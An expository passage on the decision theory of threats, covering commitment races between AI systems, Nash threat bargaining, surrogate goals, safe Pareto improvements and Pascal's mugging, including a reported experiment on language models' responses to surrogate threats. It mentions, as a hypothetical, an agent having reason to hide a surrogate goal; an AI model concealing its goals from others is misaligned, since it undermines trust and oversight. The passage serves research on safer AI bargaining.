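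Here, one agent commits "before" another if the other learns of the commitment while still free to respond, regardless of which agent committed first in time. Being able to learn of commitments can therefore be a disadvantage. If Bob has already committed, Alice saves $500 by finding out. But if he knows that she will look, he has a reason to commit. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports the argument that an agent who predicts badly can therefore do better than one who predicts well. If Alice can read Bob's mind but he can't read hers, only Bob can show the other a commitment. He commits to refuse, so she doesn't threaten him.

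Alice would then like to be known as someone who doesn't look. Functional decision theory doesn't end this contest, because both sides can follow it and each would still like to fix the policy that the other responds to. Kokotajlo thinks that adopting an updateless theory is like making many commitments at once, so agents may rush into adopting one too.

In his example of how a race could end badly, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies but have different standards for bullying. The first objects to any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The second uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of land, and the first values every unit equally while the second has no use for more than 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky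 solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, two thirds of what each could use. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. If the first insists on 67 and the second on 50, they demand 117 units in total, and each regards the other as a bully.

A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes how two AIs might each lock in a demand for 60 percent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Either AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the two conflict, but this may not solve the problem, because an AI that is known to back down gives the other a reason to ask for more.

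Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could escape the pressure by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, leaving the more modest hope that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

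### Threats that shape a settlement

John Nash modelled threats on both sides in his 1953 paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. Each player first chooses a threat, which he must carry out if they fail to agree. Both then see the threats and name their demands. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what he asked for. If not, both carry out their threats. Many pairs of demands would be stable, so Nash added a little uncertainty about which pairs are compatible. This singles out the settlement that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get if both carried out their threats.

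If utility rises in step with money and the players can pay each other, this settlement divides the gains from agreeing equally. Alice and Bob have $20,000 between them. With no threats, failing to agree leaves each with $10,000 and there is nothing to gain. If Alice threatens to press her button, failing to agree leaves her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing, so agreement saves $10,500. Half of that goes to each:

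- Alice: 9,500 + 5,250 = $14,750
- Bob: 0 + 5,250 = $5,250

Bob pays Alice $4,750, much more than her original demand, and nobody presses a button. In general, a threat is worth half the difference between the harm it would do to the other side and its cost to the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also gives Bob a button of his own, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and cost him $1,000. By this rule his button is worth $500, so he would pay $4,250 instead.

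Nash's players know each other's payoffs and threats and always settle, so they never carry out their threats. They also can't refuse to bargain. If Bob could bind himself never to pay, and did so before Alice chose her threat, she would gain nothing by threatening to press the button.

### Rules that give threats no weight

One alternative is to calculate the settlement from what each side would do if it couldn't influence the other. For Alice and Bob, that starting point is $10,000 each, so Bob owes Alice nothing. This removes the reward for threatening, but the two sides have to agree on the starting point, which brings back the baseline problem. Alice would also get $4,750 less under this rule than under Nash's. Unless she accepts it voluntarily, Bob's adherence to the rule is another commitment to refuse, which can conflict with her own commitment.

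In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested a softer version, in which an agent who receives an unfair offer sometimes accepts it, but rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by being unfair. In the land example, the second AI could accept 33 units with a probability just under 3/4. The first AI then expects slightly less from demanding 67 than the 50 it could get from an equal split. If it still demands 67 because it sincerely believes it deserves that much, the two will fight about a quarter of the time instead of always.

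Bob can use the same idea. If he pays one time in three and Alice presses whenever he refuses, her expected holding is (1/3 × 11,000) + (2/3 × 9,500) = $10,000, the same as if she made no threat. Paying slightly less often than that makes her threat unprofitable. If she threatens him anyway, he expects to lose about $7,000 instead of $10,000. More generally, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) note in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* that a player who commits first can always do at least as well as in her best Nash equilibrium if she can commit to a random mixture of actions. Committing to a single action may leave her worse off.

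### Surrogate goals

The remaining proposals are meant to make failed threats less harmful, though threats will still sometimes succeed. They were developed mainly for AI agents, whose goals and commitments may be easier to change and verify than a person's.

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) proposes that an agent adopt an extra goal for threateners to target, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent could then threaten to make the sphere instead. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses and the threatener makes the sphere, no one is harmed.

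Suppose Bob lets an AI agent manage his $10,000. He designs it so that if Alice burns $500 of her own money to punish a refusal, the agent treats that as just as bad as Bob losing everything he has. The agent gives in to 80 percent of threats, whether Alice threatens to burn her own money or destroy Bob's, and Alice always follows through when it refuses.

| What Alice threatens to do | Alice's expected holding | Bob's expected holding |
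|---|---|---|
| Destroy Bob's money | $10,700 | $7,200 |
| Burn $500 of her own | $10,700 | $9,200 |

If Alice switches, Bob gains $2,000 on average, while she neither gains nor loses. To give her a reason to switch, he might have the agent react just as strongly to her burning $490, which would leave her $2 better off on average.

Bob can't make the new threat much more attractive than that. If it were far easier to carry out than the old one, or legal where the old one was a crime, more people would threaten him. If it were harder to carry out or less effective, Alice would go back to the button. She might even punish him for adopting such a goal by targeting his real money. Baumann therefore wants the change to leave threats exactly as attractive as before, though he admits this is hard when the difficulty of carrying out threats varies between threateners and over time.

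Alice also has to believe that the agent has the new goal. Once the agent has it, revealing it would invite threats against it, which gives the agent a reason to hide it. Baumann therefore thinks the agent should announce the change before making it. He also discusses Yudkowsky's objection that the agent would then want to adopt a second meaningless goal to protect the first. Baumann answers that the agent could commit to keeping its new values, or follow an updateless theory and act as if it had them. Even if this works, Alice might apply more pressure by threatening the old and new goals together.

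*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can respond correctly to surrogate threats. Its 101 scenarios each contain an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The model should give in to both versions equally often.

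Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but two other methods worked much better. One trained the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones. The other used three separate prompts. The model first checked whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version without access to the original. The prompts were separate because a model might refuse too readily if its prompt showed that the threat was harmless.

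The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old by 2026 standards. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so it gave usable three-step results in only 55 scenarios. Oesterheld and colleagues also had to adjust their prompts because some models initially seemed never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats. They tested only the target's responses, so we don't know whether threateners would switch.

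### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal that works is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents play that leaves nobody worse off, and can leave somebody better off, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for people who have representatives play a game for them and can't estimate how the representatives will play. For example, two countries heading for war over territory could instead agree to a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting it as the war would have. They don't need to agree on those odds in advance if they can simulate the war instead of fighting it.

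In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) work through a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. In this version, the second driver can also concede, which gives her 0 and the first driver 8. She would never normally concede, because swerving always gives her more. But the drivers can use this option if they can bind themselves to share the 8.

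The two drivers agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and that the slips will determine what they do. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first gives her 3 of his 8. If both write "dare", they run a lottery with a 5/12 chance that they crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

| What the drivers choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
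|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps the relative appeal of daring and swerving the same, so a driver who would have dared on the road should write "dare" on the slip. Neither driver loses in any row.

The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally. It is reasonable for agents who maximise expected utility, since multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which gambles she prefers. But real drivers might dare more often if a crash seemed less terrible.

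The second assumption also explains why the agreement keeps some risk of a crash. Suppose the drivers agreed to get 4 each whenever both wrote "dare". Daring would then be better whatever the other driver did, so both would dare and get 4. A driver who expected the other to swerve in the original game would expect to get 5 from it, so she would reject the deal.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also looked for safe Pareto improvements in randomly generated games. Letting players pay each other made these improvements larger and much more common. The experiments did not measure how often players would agree to them.

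### When each side has a reason to agree

Even if everyone would gain from a change, each agent might prefer to opt out in the hope of a better deal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this problem for agents who do form expectations about each other. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action.

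In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both employers get 0. This may happen because each assistant expects the other to yield and so insists on its own favourite slot.

A renegotiating program also begins by insisting on its employer's favourite slot. If the other program also renegotiates and their original plans would fail, each proposes a replacement. If both propose the third slot, both employers get 1 instead of 0. If the proposals differ, the programs go back to their original plans. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player does at least as well in expectation by using some program of this kind, provided she is certain that the other won't punish her for being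 willing to renegotiate.

Players could still fail to agree on a replacement, so the programs in the main theorem propose sets of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. The theorem guarantees each player at least her worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, those where nobody can do better without somebody doing worse. In the scheduling game that payoff is 1. The theorem assumes that the players submit their programs simultaneously and that the range of possible outcomes is continuous, which lotteries can achieve. It also requires that the rule for choosing from overlapping sets never leave players worse off when they add outcomes that everyone likes at least as much. Finally, each player must be certain that the other won't respond to her extra fallback outcomes by bargaining harder.

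These fallbacks give the other side no more than it would have got by conceding completely, so it has little reason to hold out for them. The target of a threat is likewise guaranteed only that he won't end up worse off than if he had given in, and he may still have to pay.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni leads this research, acknowledges that these conditions may fail. The published version of the program offers its fallback too freely, which could encourage others to bargain harder, although this looks fixable. It is also unclear what happens when one side commits first. Agents may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt, a new bargaining problem that the theorem only partly solves.

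Alice has her own reasons to hold out. Once Bob's real money is safe, he may be tempted to have his agent refuse more often. If the agent gave in to only 30 percent of threats to burn money, making one would leave Alice with an expected $9,950, less than she already has. She would go back to threatening his money if the agent still usually gave in to that. The center therefore suggests that an agent's demands should be the same as if the other side hadn't joined the arrangement. A stricter condition is that they should match what the agent would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. An AI that demands 60 percent of a resource from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 percent without the protection, meets the first condition but fails the second.

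A surrogate goal comes too late if Alice has already bound herself to destroy Bob's money after any refusal. Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting one, for instance by requiring human approval for any change to its values when a war might leave nobody to give it. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk began testing whether language models recommend or make commitments that would unwisely prevent safe Pareto improvements. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first of these tests but gives no figures.

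## Enormous threats with tiny probabilities

Bob can lose at most $10,000 to Alice, and he can see the button. But a threatener who only has to describe a punishment can make it as large as she likes. This is a problem for a target who maximises expected utility, because a large enough punishment can outweigh almost any doubt about whether the threatener is telling the truth.

### Pascal's mugging

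Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In it, a stranger asks for five dollars. He says our world is a computer simulation, that he has magic powers from outside it, and that if he doesn't get the money he will create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. A single arrow means raising to a power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, the result is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

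Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to live as a believer. The mugger's threat is finite, but it can be just as persuasive. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, explain why the wager doesn't need an infinite reward either. Only finitely many people will ever hear the argument, so among those who give the claim a positive probability, someone gives it the lowest. A finite reward large enough to persuade that person will persuade the others too.

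In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into a promise. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, or 1 unit of utility. The mugger says he can magically provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep his promises at one in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) extra days of happy life in return for the wallet.

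- Keep the wallet: 1
- Hand it over: (1/10<sup>16</sup>) × 10<sup>18</sup> = 100

Pascal hands it over.

The same arithmetic applies to a threat. If complying costs 1 and reliably prevents a punishment that costs L, the critical risk is 1/L, which approaches zero as L grows. The argument for paying therefore needs three premises:

1. Utility is unbounded, so for any punishment there is another that is any number of times worse.
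2. As the stranger threatens more harm, the probability that he will carry it out falls more slowly than the harm rises.
3. A rational agent maximises expected utility, however small the probabilities are.

Bostrom's mugger tricks Pascal into granting the second premise. He first offers 100 livres, ten times what is in the wallet, and Pascal gives him a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying. When he raises the offer to 20,000 livres, Pascal sensibly answers that a man in an alley is much less likely to produce that much. But Pascal later states a single probability that the mugger will keep any promise at all, and the mugger names the amount only after that. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reports that the philosopher Peter Baumann objected to this step because the probability should depend on the size of the promise.

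Yudkowsky's version, which doesn't rely on the trick, uses a standard formal version of Occam's razor, in which each extra bit of information needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Twenty extra bits make it about a million times less probable. Writing out 3↑↑↑↑3 in full would take more material than the universe contains, but a very short computer program can calculate it. The stranger can therefore increase his threat enormously without making his story much more complicated.

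In a follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky adds that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show this. He would happily put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10<sup>18</sup>. Even a threat to 10<sup>100</sup> people might not be large enough, since a full description of the stranger's world could easily need 332 bits, enough to cancel out that number. The difficulty begins with numbers such as a googolplex (10 to the power of 10<sup>100</sup>), which would take a description of about 10<sup>100</sup> bits to cancel out.

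### Limiting how bad things can be

The first premise is false if utility has a limit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers an agent whose utility can't exceed 20 billion and who is asked to give up 20. If the target of a threat had a similar limit on her losses, the critical risk would be at least one in a billion, so she could refuse anyone she thought less likely than that to carry out the threat.

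Many decision theorists accept a limit on utility for reasons unrelated to muggers. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Adding one unit to every prize makes the gamble better, but its expected utility is still infinite, so expected utility theory can't rank the two. A limit rules out such gambles. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes this as a major sacrifice, because it means changing our values even in finite cases.

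A limit on utility is most plausible for a person's own pleasure, since a brain can feel only so much at once, and less plausible for harm to other people. Suppose a target's utility can fall by at most 100 units, and the deaths of a million people would lower it by 90. She would then prefer an 80 percent chance that a trillion people die, an expected loss of at most 80 units, to the certainty that a million die. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible.

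They also object that a limit makes our choices depend on things we can't affect. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world's value may already be near its upper limit, and relieving poverty on Earth would have only trivial value. Similarly, if there is a lower limit and those galaxies contained enough suffering, a threat to kill everyone on Earth would hardly matter.

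It is also unclear where to set the limit, because a mugger with a slightly better story can still succeed if it is too high, and it interferes with ordinary aims if it is too low. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines an immortal agent who reaches its limit after a million years and then starves, because no action is worth anything to it any more. A utility function that approaches its limit without reaching it would prevent this, but the agent would care less and less about everything that happened to it.

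### Ignoring small probabilities

A target could instead keep her values and treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested something like this in 1714. The threshold can't be very high, because people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, as *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out. But Pascal put the probability that the mugger was honest ten billion times lower, which leaves plenty of room for a threshold in between.

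The first problem with treating small probabilities as zero is that it allows a new kind of exploitation. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a friend who treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. You offer to roll a 20-sided die with him. He wins a penny on any number from 1 to 19 and loses everything he owns on a 20. By his rule he can't lose, so he plays as often as you like. After 20 rolls, there is a 64 percent chance that he has been ruined. With a lower threshold, the same kind of game would still ruin him, but more slowly.

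The rule's answers also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose a kidnapper will certainly shoot a hostage if the family refuses to pay. The shooting could happen in countless slightly different ways, each of which may have a probability below the threshold. A family that ignored them all would ignore a threat it fully believed. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring extremes instead of individual outcomes. Except to break ties, the family would ignore only results so bad that the chance of anything at least as bad was below the threshold, and results so good that the chance of anything at least as good was below it. Under this revised rule, the family would have to consider the shooting, but the stranger's threat could be ignored.

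Even the repaired rule gives odd results near the threshold. Creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. And a mugger whose credibility exceeds the threshold can still demand anything if his promise is large enough.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that a rational agent may ignore outcomes that are outlandish, rather than those that are merely improbable. An outcome is outlandish when it could happen only if some picture of the world that she barely believes were true. In one of his examples, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In another, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children and, in exchange for your pocket change, will release it if it snows in Los Angeles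 at dawn in seven days' time. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and pay the warlord, even if the two offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but, unlike magic, it wouldn't change anyone's understanding of how the world works.

This avoids the dice game, because rolling a 20 isn't outlandish. It doesn't protect the target from ordinary lies, as Kaczmarek acknowledges, since the warlord might keep the medicine even if it snows. The hard part is deciding how unlikely one must find a picture of the world before ignoring it. Physicists are divided between theories that each make the others look absurd. If someone has built a device that would destroy the world if one of those theories were true, they shouldn't switch it on, even if they favor another theory.

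A more general alternative to maximising expected utility uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Handing over the wallet doesn't dominate keeping it, because Pascal would be less likely to end up with at least a wallet's worth. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that if an agent is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of what the agent does, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value become dominant, but gambles that depend on a sufficiently tiny chance of an extreme payoff don't. So an agent who only has to avoid dominated options may refuse the mugger while still taking sensible risks. But keeping the wallet doesn't dominate handing it over either, so paying would also be permissible.

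### Doubting large claims more

The second premise fails if the target's doubts grow as fast as the threat. The economist Robin Hanson suggested why they should. If the lives of N people depend on one person's decision, very few of those N people can have such power themselves, so anyone who wonders whether she has it should start with a probability of roughly 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. If the stranger threatens ten times as many people, his threat becomes ten times less probable, and the expected number of deaths stays the same.

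That number is N × 1/N, or one death, which is still a good reason to hand over five dollars. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the penalty for complicated stories as well. If the stranger's story takes 100 bits to describe, the expected loss falls from one life to less than 1/10<sup>30</sup> of a life. Combining the penalties also deals with a problem that arises even without a mugger. For every N, there is some chance that N lives depend on what the target does next, and without the penalties these possibilities can add up to an infinite or undefined total.

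Hanson's reasoning depends on the number of people affected, but Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. To cover that case, the penalty has to apply to events or moments of life instead. Yudkowsky suggests that it can, since few moments could each determine what happens in 10<sup>18</sup> others.

The penalty has a serious drawback, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a stranger who promises to save a googolplex of lives. When his target refuses, he tears open the sky and shows her the controls, but she still refuses. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, she would need evidence a googolplex times more likely if he was honest than if he wasn't. No experience could provide that, because the chance that her brain has malfunctioned is always greater than one in a googolplex. Later a colleague shows her simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The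 equations imply that humanity's descendants could number a googolplex, which would give people alive today enormous influence, so she has to reject this theory too.

This happens only with extraordinarily large numbers. Yudkowsky supposes that people on Earth might affect 10<sup>80</sup> future centuries of life. The penalty then sets the starting probability that they are in that position at around one in 10<sup>68</sup>. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome this, and human eyes deliver far more than that every second.

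The penalty also allows the target to pay. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest than if he is lying. The target's probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to a billion/N, and the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, whatever N is. She pays even though she is still almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky found this odd. He thought that if he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability had been wrong and start again. He also thought a mugger couldn't get the same result by asking him to imagine the sky opening. He knew of no better solution than the two penalties together, but he described the problem as wide open.

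Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, avoids enormous numbers and magic. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will wipe out humanity. The brewery whose beer he is drinking also makes vaccines, and it needs another £2 for its electricity bill. Unless he buys the stranger a pint, the vaccine will come too late. Pascal gives the first claim a one-in-a-billion chance and the second one in a million, so he thinks the whole story has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true. But if humanity survives for as long as the Earth stays habitable, around ten quadrillion more people could live. The pint therefore saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99 percent likely to die out early anyway, but that still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days. (The mugger in the story says 200, which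 is a slip.)

The leverage penalty gives Pascal little help here, because he already has excellent evidence that he lives early in human history. He can also face this difficulty without meeting a stranger. For example, one route to the shops might carry a slightly higher risk of crashing into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal suggests that such risks balance out, and the mugger answers that they are unlikely to balance exactly. Hiller and Hasan (2023) defend a version of Pascal's suggestion in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. The next section covers their version because it depends on what other possible agents might do.

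### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Each way of refusing discussed so far has an awkward consequence, and Beckstead and Thomas prove that some awkwardness is unavoidable. In their story, you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one worth ten times as much but very slightly less likely to work. Then he makes a similar offer for the new ticket, and so on.

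| Exchanges made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>1,000</sup> | 37% |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | Less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Every exchange looks like an improvement, but anyone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond. Under a timid theory, you can turn down one of the exchanges because of its tiny extra risk, no matter how much larger the prize is. Under a reckless theory, you should give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something large enough. Under an intransitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

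The proof generalises the story, starting from any certain good. Unless the theory is timid, a large enough increase in the prize always outweighs a slight fall in probability. A finite number of these trades can bring the probability down to any positive level, however low. If betterness is transitive, the final long shot is better than the original certainty, so the theory is reckless.

The argument applies to threats if the exchanges run backwards, with suffering in place of happiness. The target starts with a chance of less than one in 10<sup>21</sup> of suffering for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years. At each step she can make the suffering ten times shorter by making it very slightly more likely. After 50,000 steps she is certain to suffer for one year. If every step is an improvement, the certain year is better than the tiny risk she began with. If she accepts this reasoning, she should give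 a mugger a year of her life to remove that risk.

Expected-utility theory with unbounded utility is reckless, while bounded utility and the repaired rule for ignoring small probabilities are timid. Someone with intransitive preferences could pay a little for each of the devil's exchanges, then pay again to get her first ticket back, leaving her with the same ticket and less money.

Recklessness causes problems besides paying muggers. An agent who takes the St Petersburg gamble always wins a finite amount, yet she values the gamble above any finite amount. So whatever she wins, she would rather swap it for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that a gamble of this kind exists for every reckless theory that satisfies some weak conditions, whether or not it uses expected utility. Reckless agents also have to prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, which leads back to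 Pascal's wager.

The leverage penalty doesn't avoid this result, because it concerns what to believe, and the probabilities in the devil's exchanges are known. A reckless agent with the penalty in her prior would still accept all 50,000 exchanges. But nobody outside the story knows such probabilities for certain, so with the penalty she may meet few long shots that look worth taking.

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests deciding without the theory when values become huge, as people did for most of history. Most people would probably do that in the alley. His suggestion doesn't settle how large a threat has to be before the theory stops applying, and the brewery story shows that this isn't always obvious.

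### Planning for the next mugger

Nora did better by planning to refuse, because most blackmailers then left her alone. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, asks whether planning can also help Pascal. In Russell's dialogue, set after the first mugging, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people with unbounded utility functions and that he will probably lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal can bind himself tonight to a plan for dealing with the next mugger.

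If Pascal expects to judge tomorrow's evidence correctly, planning tonight makes no difference. The probability he will give any mugger's claim tomorrow is the same one he gives it tonight when he supposes that they meet. So if accepting the mugger's offer will look good to him tomorrow, planning to accept it already looks good tonight.

Arnauld's better argument is that Pascal might misjudge the probability. People are bad at estimating tiny probabilities, and confusing 10<sup>−16</sup> with 10<sup>−19</sup> could make a bad deal look good. In Russell's first model, half of all muggers have a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of being honest and half have a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his estimate is a guess between the two. Whatever he guesses, the true chance averages about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. The mugger asks for his estimate, then promises just enough happiness to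 make the deal look worth 1.5 wallets at that estimate.

| Pascal's estimate | Days of happiness promised | Value by his estimate | Value by tonight's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−16</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10<sup>−20</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.5 | About 7,500 |

Pascal should plan to refuse a mugger who seems relatively honest and to pay one who seems especially dishonest. This strange result arises because a very low estimate of a mugger's honesty is likely to be too low, and the mugger has increased his promise to compensate for the low estimate.

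Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and use the average. Arnauld agrees, but real people aren't completely hopeless at judging strangers. They should give some weight to how a mugger looks, and they can misjudge how much. In any case, the first model would only halve the value of a deal that seemed to be worth 100, so Pascal should still have accepted the original offer.

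Russell's second model allows larger errors. Tonight Pascal thinks the chance that tomorrow's mugger is honest is around 10<sup>−16</sup>, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The estimate he makes tomorrow is as likely to be too high as too low, and its error has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Russell reports that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10<sup>−12</sup> by 225, so he should refuse an offer that seems to be worth 100 wallets but accept one that seems to be worth 1,000. He should multiply an estimate of 10<sup>−20</sup> by about 1,500, so he should pay that mugger even for a deal that seems to be worth a hundredth of a wallet.

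The figure of 225 seems to be a mistake. Given an estimate of 10<sup>−12</sup>, the middle of Pascal's range in the model is about 10<sup>−14.8</sup>, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude. The average of this range is about 1,500 times its middle, or 2.6 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, because the few highest probabilities contribute most of the average. Pascal should therefore raise his estimate slightly and accept the offer that seems to be worth 100 wallets. Under the model, he should still distrust higher estimates, but less than Russell reports. For example, he should divide an estimate of 10<sup>−10</sup> by about 9 instead of Russell's 5,000.

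Russell's main conclusions don't depend on these figures. Allowing for errors changes how large a promise has to be before Pascal should plan to accept it, and sometimes favours the less trustworthy mugger, but there is always a large enough promise.

### Paying again and again

Pascal is delighted when Arnauld warns him about the gang, because every further mugging brings him more expected utility. To most people this looks like proof that something is wrong. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes the mugging as a money pump, a series of deals that leaves an agent worse off than if he had done nothing, and points out that the mugger can repeat it until the victim is broke. The mugger could also ask for something other than money, such as help in bombing a building.

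Strictly speaking, a money pump guarantees a loss, as it does for the agent who pays to get her first ticket back, whereas Pascal isn't certain to lose. If he gives up a wallet every day for ten years, and each mugger independently has a one in 10<sup>16</sup> chance of being honest, the chance that at least one of them will reward him is less than one in a trillion. He knows this and thinks that chance is worth the wallets. An opponent can fairly object that he will almost certainly end up poor and that strangers can make him do nearly anything, but someone who accepts long shots in general has already accepted outcomes of that kind.

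The exploitation does raise the cost of paying. Pascal should count later muggings as part of the cost of his first payment, just as the shopkeeper had to count the gang's later demands. Suppose everything he will ever own is worth 10,000 wallets, and muggers will eventually take it all if he pays once. The promise of 10<sup>18</sup> happy days is worth only 100 wallets to him, so he should refuse. But he can't lose more than 10,000 wallets, and the mugger can promise more days. At the same probability, a promise of 10<sup>21</sup> days is worth 100,000 wallets, so he should accept it and expect to be ruined.

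A reputation for refusing runs into the same difficulty. It would deter muggers who only want money, but a being with powers from outside the universe has no obvious need for five dollars. The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* wants to use a video of the encounter to make a point at a conference on decision theory. If refusing deters only frauds, it can save Pascal at most the money they would have taken, and the harm from a genuine threat can always be greater than that loss.

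An agent that can alter its own values could also try to make itself immune to threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and meets someone who threatens to eradicate paperclips throughout the universe. The AI might change its utility function in advance so that giving in to such threats no longer maximises it. But it would have to judge that change by its present utility function, and by that standard becoming immune is another policy of refusing. If utility is unbounded, a tiny chance that a genuine threatener would carry out the threat despite the change can outweigh everything the AI would save.

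The argument from exploitation can succeed if utility has a limit. If no reward could be worth more than 10<sup>19</sup> happy days to Pascal, no promise with a one in 10<sup>16</sup> chance of being kept could be worth more than 1,000 wallets. He should then refuse all such promises to protect the 10,000 wallets he would otherwise lose, even though a single payment, considered alone, would still look worthwhile.

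## Agents who would punish compliance or reward refusal

In the alley, Pascal considers only the remote possibility that the mugger will reward him for paying. But another being with the same powers might reward people who keep their wallets, or punish people who hand them over. A being of either kind is an opposing agent. If Pascal gives any probability to such an agent, he has to include it in his calculation of expected utility.

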